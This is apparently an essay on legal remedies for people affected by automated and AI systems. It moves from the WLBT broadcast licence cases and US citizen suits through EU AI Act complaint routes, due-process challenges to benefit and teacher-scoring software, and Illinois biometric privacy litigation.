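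When WLBT applied again for renewal in 1964, the United Church of Christ, one of its local congregations and two civil rights leaders asked to oppose the application. The church had monitored a typical week of programmes to show how little Black people appeared, though they made up almost 45% of the population in the station's main area. The FCC rejected the request because it admitted only objectors who had an economic stake or whose signal would suffer interference. It then renewed the licence for a year, on condition that the station improve.

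The D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966) reversed that decision. Judge Warren Burger pointed out that the FCC's rule would admit a manufacturer that competed with a station's owner only in selling appliances, yet exclude the station's audience. The FCC argued that it could protect viewers itself. But it acknowledged that it couldn't monitor thousands of stations, and Burger noted that years of complaints about WLBT had left it "virtually unmoved". The court held that the FCC had to admit some of the objectors as parties and hold a hearing.

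Burger meant this right only for "responsible" groups with roots in the community, such as churches and unions, and he let the FCC make rules about how many to admit. He doubted that they would overwhelm the agency, because hearings are expensive and lawyers can't expect a share of any damages. For the same reasons, a rejected applicant with no organisation behind her would gain little from such a right.

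The FCC let the objectors take part, held a hearing and in 1968 renewed the licence again, this time for three years. The hearing examiner had treated the viewers like plaintiffs who had to prove their case, although the station was applying for the licence. In the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Commun. of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969), Burger found the FCC's conduct of the case "beyond repair" and told it to invite other applicants for the channel. A nonprofit group took over the station in 1971, sixteen years after the sign appeared.

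### Reviewing a regulator that does nothing

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a person harmed by a federal agency's action can ask a court to review it. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), companies that sold data processing sued after the federal bank regulator let banks sell it too. The Supreme Court allowed the suit. It required a challenger to show an injury in fact and an interest "arguably within the zone of interests" that the statute in question protects or regulates.

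Most affected people would pass the zone-of-interests test. For example, a Black patient disadvantaged by a hospital's software was plainly within the zone when the Justice Department dropped its rule against discriminatory effects in December 2025, because Title VI exists to protect people like her. An investor in a company that sells bias audits might also lose money from the change, but Congress did not pass Title VI to protect investors.

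*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) concerned an agency's refusal to act, whereas dropping a rule is an action. Prisoners on death row in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, because the agency had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and all nine justices ruled against the prisoners. Justice Rehnquist wrote that courts should presume they can't review a refusal to enforce. He reasoned that an agency has to weigh its budget, its priorities and its chances of winning, and that it doesn't coerce anybody when it refuses to act.

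The presumption does not hold if Congress has told the agency when it must act, and the justices did not decide whether it protects an agency that abandons its responsibilities altogether. The EEOC's 2025 instruction to close complaints that rest only on disparate impact is closer to abandonment than a single refusal to act would be. But applicants can sue the employer themselves, and courts usually treat that as a reason not to let them sue the EEOC.

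Someone hit by a driverless car can petition the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of car safety, to investigate a defect. The agency must answer within 120 days and publish its reasons if it refuses. But in *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), a case about Ford cars, the federal appeals court in Washington held that it couldn't review such a refusal.

An affected person would do better to ask for a rule. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), about greenhouse gases from cars, the Supreme Court held that courts can review an agency's refusal to make a rule, though they defer heavily to the agency. The parents of the girl in Santa Monica could ask for a speed limit for driverless cars beside schools. If the agency refused and they sued, it would have to defend its reasons in court.

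### Suing the polluter yourself

Section 304 of the Clean Air Act of 1970 lets "any person" sue a company that breaks an emission limit. Congress included it partly because it doubted that officials would enforce the Act on their own. The person must first give 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which gives the company time to comply and the officials time to sue. If officials are already pursuing the company diligently in court, the person can join their case but can't start a separate one.

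If she wins, the judge can order the company to comply and fine it for each day of violation. The fines go to a federal fund for enforcing the Act, though the judge can direct up to $100,000 to projects such as cleaning up local air. She can recover her legal costs but not damages, so a citizen suit is a poor remedy for a serious injury but a good one for small harms to many people, like the gym member's lost place on the waiting list.

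Section 304 also lets people sue the EPA for failing to do something the Act gives it no choice about, most often meeting a deadline. *Heckler* doesn't bar these suits. The judge can order the agency to decide by a certain date but can't tell it what to decide.

### Standing in citizen suits

A citizen plaintiff in federal court still needs a concrete injury of her own. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group used a similar provision in the Endangered Species Act to challenge a rule exempting American-funded projects abroad from a duty to consult on endangered species. Two of its members had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka, where such projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards, and hoped to go back, but they had not set dates or bought tickets. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that "some day" intentions were not an imminent injury, and that Congress can't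 turn everybody's interest in seeing the law obeyed into an individual right to sue.

The plaintiffs in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) lived much closer to the problem. Laidlaw ran a hazardous waste incinerator in South Carolina and had exceeded the mercury limit in its water permit 489 times. The trial judge found no proof that this had harmed the river, but local people testified that they had stopped fishing, swimming or picnicking there because they feared the pollution. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was enough for them to sue. They had to show injury to themselves rather than to the river, and the Court found their fear reasonable. It also held that fines paid to the government helped the plaintiffs by deterring further violations.

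*Laidlaw* also shows how a company can try to use the notice period to block a lawsuit. After receiving the group's notice, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it, drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the group could sue. The trial judge did not count this as diligent prosecution and later fined Laidlaw $405,800, which was 37% of the roughly $1.09 million it had saved by not complying.

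A mother who stops letting her daughter walk to school because driverless cars keep breaking the speed limit there is in much the same position as the neighbours in *Laidlaw*. Someone in another state who reads about robotaxi accidents is closer to the travellers in *Lujan*. A job applicant would have to show that she was likely to face the same software again. The rule in *TransUnion* that risk alone can't support a claim for damages matters less, because plaintiffs can't get damages in citizen suits.

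Duties to publish information are harder to enforce through citizen suits. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file public reports on its toxic chemicals, and filed them only after receiving notice of a suit. The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing because fines paid to the Treasury would not remedy the harm of receiving the reports late. A company that hid its AI test results could likewise defeat a suit by publishing them before the notice period ended.

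### The European right to complain

Article 77 of the GDPR lets a person complain to a data protection authority about how an organisation has used her data. Under Article 78 she can take the authority to court if she disagrees with its decision, or if three months pass without news of her complaint. Article 79 gives her a separate claim against the organisation, so she doesn't have to wait for the authority.

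The Court of Justice has explained in two cases how far an authority must go in handling a complaint. Both came from Hesse, the German state whose data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint about her credit score. In C-26/22 (2023), two people had come out of insolvency with their remaining debts cancelled. The public register deleted this information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. The commissioner saw nothing wrong and argued that a complaint is like a petition, which an authority only has to consider and answer. The court held instead that an authority must investigate with due diligence, and that judges can review its decision in full, on the facts as well as the law. It also ruled that SCHUFA couldn't keep the information longer than the public register did.

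In C-768/21 (2024), a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without authority. The bank disciplined the employee, who promised in writing not to do it again. The commissioner took no further action, but the customer wanted a fine. The court held that a complainant has no right to have a fine imposed. An authority that finds a breach must respond appropriately, but it can exceptionally take no corrective action if the organisation has already fixed the problem.

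A European whose complaint leads to no action is still much better off than the prisoners in *Heckler*, because a judge will at least examine why the authority did nothing. British complainants have less recourse. In *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the UK's data protection regulator can close a complaint without deciding whether anyone broke the law, even though the wording the court had to apply came from the GDPR.

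### What a complaint under the AI Act gets

More people can complain under Article 85 of the EU AI Act than under the GDPR. Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the system has not affected them. But according to the text reproduced in *EU AI Act*, the authority only has to ensure that complaints are "taken into account" in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures. The article sets no time limit and gives no right to a decision. The Act also has no equivalent of Article 78 of the GDPR, so whether a court would review the authority's failure to respond depends mostly on national administrative law.

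Some complaints go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the office is the sole supervisor of AI inside very large online platforms and of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A European in Ashley St. Clair's position could use this route against Grok, since xAI makes both the chatbot and its model. The 2026 amendment also bans certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

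An affected person can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* by filling in a form and giving their name, and they receive a reference number. The Commission promises to tell them if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit, but not how the case ends. They can't use the tool to complain that a developer broke the rules for the underlying general-purpose models, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is only for companies that build systems on those models.

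The AI Office has strong powers if it chooses to act. Under the 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, it can enter premises, copy records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. The company receives the preliminary findings and can see the file, but the amendment gives the complainant neither right. The complainant is in roughly the same position as WLBT's viewers before 1966. The office is also small for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff.

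### Countries without an authority

Complaints about most other systems, including most hiring tools, go to a national market surveillance authority. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate one, along with a notifying authority to supervise the bodies that certify AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 member states had designated both by 17 June 2026. Twelve, including France, Germany and Spain, had designated only one or were still working from drafts and announcements. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

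The count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark because a 2025 law named its Agency for Digital Government. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that when the Act's labelling rules for deepfakes took effect in August 2026, the responsible ministry said it was still choosing the supervisors. This is probably because the 2025 law covers only part of the Act. A bill to settle the matter had lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain.

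The gap affects other regulators too. Every member state has named bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, and a rejected applicant could take her case to one of them. Under the amended Article 77, that body gets a company's AI documentation through the market surveillance authority, so in a country without such an authority it has nobody to ask for the documentation.

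The European Commission can take governments that miss deadlines to court. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission itself over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

### Representative actions

Consumer organisations can go to court without waiting for a regulator. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020) lets approved bodies, called qualified entities, bring representative actions on behalf of many consumers against traders that break listed EU laws. *Article 110* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, added the Act to that list with effect from 27 July 2026. A Danish consumer group could therefore ask a judge to stop a company from publishing unlabelled deepfakes even though no supervisor is in place, provided Danish law has been updated to include the AI Act.

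Governments choose the qualified entities. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be a nonprofit that has worked publicly for consumers for at least a year, is independent of traders and publishes its sources of funding. Countries can apply looser criteria for domestic cases, and can approve an organisation for a single case. An affected person can't bring the action herself, so she has to persuade an organisation to bring it.

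An injunction is fairly easy to seek. The organisation doesn't have to name or consult the people affected, or prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. Some countries require it to talk to the company first, but it can sue if the company hasn't stopped within two weeks. Compensation is harder. Depending on the country, people must either opt in or not opt out, and those who live abroad must always opt in. The remedy must also already exist in EU or national law. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, so the organisation would need to base that claim on other law, such as national tort law.

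The action protects only consumers, whom the directive defines as people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession. The definition does not require a purchase, so it seems to cover a pedestrian, a tenant or a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered. A job applicant may not qualify because she is pursuing her profession. The action will usually not cover people assessed by a benefits office or the police, because those bodies are not acting as traders. It is therefore weakest for people affected by AI in recruitment, public benefits and policing, all of which the AI Act treats as high-risk areas.

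### A licence hearing for hiring software

A legislature that wanted to give applicants the position that WLBT's viewers won could write:

> A company must have a licence from the Agency, renewable every three years, to screen more than 100,000 job applicants a year with an automated system. Ninety days before it decides on a renewal, the Agency must publish the company's test results and all complaints about the system. An organisation that represents applicants may oppose the renewal, with the same rights as the company to see evidence, call witnesses and appeal. If the two sides dispute the facts, the Agency must hold a hearing, at which the company must prove that it has kept to the conditions of its licence.

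The last sentence is there because the viewers had the burden of proof in the WLBT hearing. The clause can impose a duty to explain as well as a duty of safety, since the conditions could include answering rejected applicants.

People affected by AI systems usually have no licence renewal to challenge. WLBT had to ask the FCC to renew its licence every few years, but a company that sells hiring software in the United States generally doesn't need anyone's permission. Under the EU AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own systems. Some biometric systems will need an independent certificate, which lasts at most four years, but outsiders have no part in its renewal.

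People affected by driverless cars come closest to being able to make a regulator act. California requires permits for robotaxi services, and in August 2023 its utilities commission considered San Francisco's objections before voting 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo expand. That October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the state's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, a quicker response than is possible for regulators that have no permit to withdraw.

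Licensing would be expensive and would favour large companies that can afford hearings. Software also changes much faster than a television station, so by the time of a hearing held every three years, the version that produced the complaints may no longer be in use. The hearing would therefore have to judge the company's record.

### A citizen suit for robotaxis

A citizen suit doesn't need a licence, but it does need a measurable limit and public evidence of who exceeds it:

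> A company that operates driverless cars must publish every month, for each school zone, how many times its cars exceeded 15 mph while children were arriving or leaving. Anyone who regularly walks or cycles through a zone may sue a company that has exceeded the limit there in two or more months, after giving the company and the attorney general 60 days' notice. They may not sue if the attorney general is already pursuing the company diligently in court over the same violations. The judge may order the company to comply and to pay up to $10,000 per violation into a road safety fund. If the company loses, the judge must order it to pay the legal costs of the person who sued.

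Limiting the right to people who regularly pass through the zone follows *Laidlaw*, and it should satisfy a federal judge as long as the violations are continuing. The word "diligently" is meant to stop a company from arranging a friendly lawsuit against itself. The clause provides no compensation to anyone who is hurt, so it would have helped the girl in Santa Monica only if it had made the car slow down before it reached her.

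Clean Air Act permits make large factories monitor and report their own emissions, so a plaintiff can often prove her case from the company's figures. Few AI laws require anything similar, though New York City makes employers publish bias audits of some hiring tools and relies on complaints to enforce the rule. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems, but EDRi objects that the 2026 amendment cut what companies must enter when they decide that a system in a high-risk area isn't itself high-risk. They no longer have to publish their reasons or the countries where they sell the system.

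Legislators could also create a citizen suit to enforce the duty to explain refusals, for example by making lenders publish the share of refused applicants who received reasons on time. An applicant who never received reasons could then use the lender's figures to show that it had also failed to give them on time to thousands of others.

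## What can people claim when the deployer is a government?

A disabled woman whose care budget a state agency has cut can sue without a contract, a defective product or a statute written for her benefit, because constitutions bind public bodies directly and administrative law confines them to the powers legislators gave them. She doesn't need a citizen suit or a licence hearing. In the United States she would normally use section 1983, and *Medina* doesn't block her claim because her right comes from the Constitution, not from a funding condition.

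People can bring claims against the deployer, such as a benefits agency, school district or police force, but these claims rarely reach the company that supplied the software. They work well for making an agency explain a decision, and can also impose a limited safety duty to check that the system works. Most of the programs in the leading cases were simple by today's standards, but judges objected to their errors and secrecy, which machine learning makes harder to deal with.

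### Two benefit cases and three factors

The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City had been stopping welfare payments before offering recipients a full hearing. The Supreme Court treated the payments as something close to property. It held that the city had to give recipients its reasons and a hearing before cutting them off, because people wrongly left with no income could not be expected to wait months for a correction.

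*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) was less generous. A federal agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reading his questionnaire and his medical reports. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough for him, partly because disability benefits don't depend on poverty and medical reports are fairly reliable. Judges still use the three factors it weighed:

- how much the person stands to lose
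- how likely the current procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government

Suppose software cuts a man's home care from 40 hours a week to 28, a serious loss if he can't get out of bed alone. If the letter gives only the new total, he can't discover that the software has wrongly recorded him as able to walk. The agency already holds that record, so adding it to the letter costs almost nothing. A hearing for every recipient before any cut would cost far more, which gives the agency a reasonable argument against it under *Eldridge*. The factors therefore support an explanation more strongly than a hearing. The agency might defend the software as more consistent than its staff, but that defense is persuasive only if the agency has tested the software, because a consistent program repeats its mistakes in every case.

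### Idaho's care budgets

Adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho can have Medicaid pay for care at home instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor recorded how much help each person needed with things like eating and washing, and the state's software turned the answers into a budget. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation and made further adjustments for her other needs. The state cut some budgets by as much as 40%, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. It then called its formula a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, has represented the participants since they sued in 2012.

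The federal court soon blocked the cuts, and in March 2016 Judge Winmill examined the software in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*. Idaho had started with 3,512 participants' records but built the tool from only 733, largely because many of the others were wrong or incomplete. One record listed a budget of $24 million. Idaho's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or 360 to 540 of the programme's about 3,600 participants. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered by hand, but the state had abolished that review.

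With error rates like these, the *Eldridge* factors clearly favoured the participants. Winmill held that Idaho had to define what participants must prove on appeal, give reasons when it rejected an appeal, and ensure each participant had a competent helper. He also held that the tool's unreliability itself violated due process, because it took away people's benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to produce a plan for improving the tool and testing it regularly, which is as close as the American cases come to a safety duty.

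The state had also kept participants from using their own completed assessment booklets at hearings because the publisher feared losing sales if people copied them. The judge found that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed the publisher's concern, and suggested letting participants see the scoring pages under a confidentiality order.

Idaho settled and agreed to build a new tool, aiming to finish within two years. It chose another assessment, whose publisher refused to let participants read the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that hiding the manual was "antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho (2023). The publisher then stopped working with the state, which had to start again. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline and ordered it to pay a year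 of the participants' legal costs for monitoring the settlement. The judge conceded that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise agreements like this. Idaho was still choosing an assessment in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

The delay has harmed participants less than it might seem because, until the new tool is ready, each of them keeps the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. But due process governs how the state calculates a person's budget, not how much legislators spend. In 2026, legislators cut $21.8 million from payments to the companies that provide some of this care, News From The States reports.

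### Secret scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the state average, using software from the company SAS. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS would not show its code to the teachers or the district, and the district never checked the scores. It also refused to correct individual mistakes, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

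The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let their claim about unfair procedure go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal must be able to show that the evidence against her is wrong, and even the union's expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, had failed to reproduce the scores. The district could not rely on SAS's trade secrets to dismiss people, even though SAS was entitled to keep them. Smith wrote that the right remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

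Smith rejected the argument that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be constitutional. Under the usual test a government's method only has to be rational, and he accepted that it may use "blunt tools". The teachers therefore had a strong right to check the calculation but almost no right to a formula that measured teaching well. Winmill's ruling on Idaho's tool was more demanding, probably because the state's own figures showed that the tool got hundreds of budgets wrong.

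The district also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. That argument had worked in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consult a secret risk score in sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence. The argument failed in Houston because the district's targets showed how much the scores mattered. Five months after the ruling, the district settled, agreeing not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher who can't independently test them and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*.

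Teachers could bring this claim because their contracts gave them a property right in their jobs. An applicant whom software rejects for a teaching post usually has no such right, since the Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that wanting a public job doesn't create one. Due process would therefore do little for Derek Mobley even if every employer he applied to had been a government.

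### Getting money back in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud. The system could issue a fraud finding because someone had not returned a questionnaire or had chosen certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency demanded the benefits back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. It stopped the automatic findings around August 2015. Its review later found that about 93% of the findings the software had made alone were wrong.

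Getting compensation was difficult. States are generally immune from damages in federal court, and officials are liable only if they broke clearly established law, which seldom exists for a new technology because few earlier cases involve it. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for two agency supervisors because they had not broken clearly established law. A lower court had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The software had targeted the four remaining plaintiffs but not immediately deprived them of benefits, and the state offered them several procedural protections first.

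Other claimants did better under the state's own constitution. In July 2022 Michigan's highest court held by four votes to three, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people can claim damages from the state for violating its constitution. About 40,000 workers could benefit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* quotes two exceptions, which apply where the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or where another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The state agreed that October to settle for $20 million. By contrast, a month before *Bauserman*, the US Supreme Court had "all but eliminated" damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

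Australia has paid far more over its Robodebt scheme, which looked for overpaid benefits between 2015 and 2019 by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software divided her income by 26 and recorded earnings of A$1,000 for every fortnight she was on benefits, when she had earned nothing. In November 2019, after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in court, the government conceded that this averaging could not prove she owed it. Her case relied on ordinary administrative law, under which an agency can't demand a debt that its statute doesn't support, and involved no constitutional right.

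The government refunded about A$750 million and cancelled other debts. In 2021 a judge approved a class settlement that paid out another A$112 million. He found that officials should have seen that many people on benefits have irregular incomes, but he blamed a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021). A public inquiry then found that officials had received advice in 2014 that the scheme would be unlawful without new legislation. The claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That averages A$3,800 for each of the roughly 125,000 people who registered. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

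### European claims before anyone loses anything

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from several agencies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. It scored people, and those with the highest scores could expect an investigation, sometimes with a home visit, according to Leiden University's *Risk profiling act SyRI off the table* (2020). Five organisations and two individuals sued under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, so they did not have to show that a score had cost them money. An American in their position would probably have no due process claim, for much the same reason that the last plaintiffs in *Cahoo* lost.

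In February 2020 the court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, a welfare surveillance system, violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Nazir, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, reports that the court's main objections were that nobody outside the government could check how the system worked and that it might discriminate against people in poor neighbourhoods. Nazir also writes that the government had to stop the profiling. Bouter (2020), a Dutch blogger, correctly notes that the judgment only made the legislation non-binding, and concludes that the government could still use the system. But the agencies needed that legislation to pool their data, and the government abandoned SyRI without appealing.

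British courts have also ruled for someone who had lost nothing. South Wales Police twice used facial recognition cameras in Cardiff when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was nearby. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that this was unlawful, partly because the force had never made sure that the software wasn't biased by race or sex, as equality law required. The court held that the supplier's decision to keep its training data confidential did not excuse the force. Bridges won only a declaration, and the police later resumed using the cameras under new rules.

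In another 2020 case, *Johnson*, the Court of Appeal found it irrational for the government not to fix benefit software that counted two months' wages in one month whenever a weekend or bank holiday moved payday. The government had stressed the cost of changing an automated system. English judges seem more willing than Judge Smith was in the Houston case to reject a formula that produces absurd results.

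Spain's highest court went furthest on disclosure in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio, a nonprofit, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for discounted electricity. Lower courts had refused, citing copyright and security. Civio was not applying for the discount and relied on a general right to public information. The state owned BOSCO, however, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a private supplier owns the code.

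### When a private company counts as the state

A court can make a public body choose between disclosing a supplier's method and giving up the software, but the supplier can usually withdraw, as Idaho's publisher did. The public body can avoid the problem by requiring disclosure in the purchase contract.

Michigan's claimants sued the suppliers FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, which had helped build and manage MiDAS. The companies argued that they were not the state and so couldn't violate anyone's constitutional rights. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument and found enough evidence that the companies had caused the harm for the claim to continue. He did not decide whether they were liable.

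Lawson's ruling is unusual because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts states, and a private company doesn't become a state actor just by working for one. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting as the state when it dismissed staff, even though nearly all its money was public. Employees of the jam maker Smucker's lost a similar argument in 2023 after the company applied a federal contractors' vaccination rule to them. Bradley's *Smucker's Out of a Jam* (2023) lists what would have changed the result: a job that only governments have traditionally done, joint action with the government, or government compulsion.

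A few private defendants meet one of these conditions. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a private doctor was a state actor because he treated prisoners under a contract with the state and they could see no other doctor. A company whose software decides who has committed benefit fraud has a comparable role, especially if it designed the rules together with officials, but a company that screens applicants for private employers does not.

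Britain's Human Rights Act covers private bodies that perform "functions of a public nature", but in *YL v Birmingham City Council* (2007) the House of Lords excluded a private care home that looked after a resident at the council's expense. Parliament reversed the result for care homes the following year. Other private deployers remain outside the Act unless a court finds that they perform public functions. In the United States, a teacher at a private school that bought the software Houston used to score its teachers would have no due process claim.

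## Does a right to sue change what companies do?

Constitutional claims rarely apply to private companies, so legislators who want to bind an employer or a software firm have to pass a statute and choose who will enforce it. Colorado chose its attorney general. Illinois lets people sue companies that mishandle their fingerprints or face scans. In New York City, job applicants depend on a city agency to enforce a law on hiring software.

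The Illinois law covers any private company that collects the data, so people can bring claims against developers or deployers. The New York law applies only to deployers. Neither law requires companies to explain their decisions. The Illinois law mostly requires companies to ask permission, and the New York law requires employers to test for bias and tell candidates they use the software.

### Fixed damages in Illinois

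Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Legislators passed it after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and nobody knew who would end up with the prints. Before collecting such data, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It must also store the data carefully, publish a schedule for destroying them and never sell them.

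Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue, according to the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Right of action*. A successful plaintiff gets actual losses or a fixed sum, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The guide Recording Law gives the fixed sums as $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

The Six Flags amusement park scanned 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach's thumb for a season pass. His mother said that nobody had told the family about the scan or asked for written consent. Six Flags replied that the boy had suffered no harm. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that he could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation of his rights under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes the court's reasoning that liability without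 proof of injury gives companies the "strongest possible incentive" to obey. The court also noted that private lawsuits are the only way to enforce the Act.

The next question was how to count violations. Latrina Cothron, a manager at the restaurant chain White Castle, scanned her finger to see her pay slips and use the computer. She alleged that the company first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the Act took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 workers, which is about 1,800 scans per worker at $1,000 each. The majority said judges could award less, and invited legislators to reconsider the Act.

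Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act in August 2024. A person can now recover the fixed sum for only one violation, however often the company scanned her (Benesch, *Illinois Amends Biometric Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages*, 2024). On that basis, White Castle would have owed about $9.5 million for negligence. It settled for roughly $9.4 million.

*Rosenbach* led to many more lawsuits, many from workers who clocked in by scanning a finger or hand. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, counted 9 cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 in the year after that, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank.

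Facebook paid the largest settlement, $650 million in 2021, for identifying people in users' photographs without consent. Google paid $100 million and TikTok $92 million. The railway company BNSF lost the first jury trial under the Act, over fingerprints taken from 45,600 truck drivers at its gates. The judge set aside the $228 million award because damages under the Act are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

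### What the lawsuits changed

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photographs from websites and sold police forces and some businesses a tool that identifies a face by searching them. The people in the photographs weren't its users, and most had never heard of it. After some of them began suing under the Illinois Act in early 2020, Clearview told a federal court that it was closing the accounts of all its private customers and all customers in Illinois. In 2022 it settled with the ACLU and other groups, agreeing to permanently stop giving most private businesses nationwide access to its database and to stop serving the police in Illinois for five years.

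The class action for money achieved less. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so in March 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gives the class a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million based on a 2024 valuation. As a result, people in Clearview's database stand to gain if it sells more searches. More than twenty state attorneys general had objected to the settlement, partly because it did nothing to restrict what Clearview does.

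Still, the Illinois suits achieved more than European regulators, who have fined Clearview a total of nearly €100 million with no sign that it has paid. The company has no office in the EU, but it had to obey the courts where the Illinois plaintiffs sued.

Other companies have kept products out of Illinois. Sony didn't sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognises people by their faces. In December 2025 Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera business, launched a feature that identifies visitors, but didn't offer it in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon. A doorbell can't get written consent from a delivery driver before it scans his face, so the Act works much like a ban on scanning bystanders' faces.

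Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021, nine months after a judge approved the settlement, and promised to delete the face templates of more than a billion people. This decision is harder to attribute to the lawsuit, because the company gave public concern and unclear regulation as its reasons and also faced legal pressure elsewhere.

The change may be small for employees. The Act lets an employer make consent a condition of the job, so a company can comply by adding a consent form to the papers a new worker signs.

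### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required an annual independent audit of certain automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion. The audit compares how the tool treats candidates of different races and sexes. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

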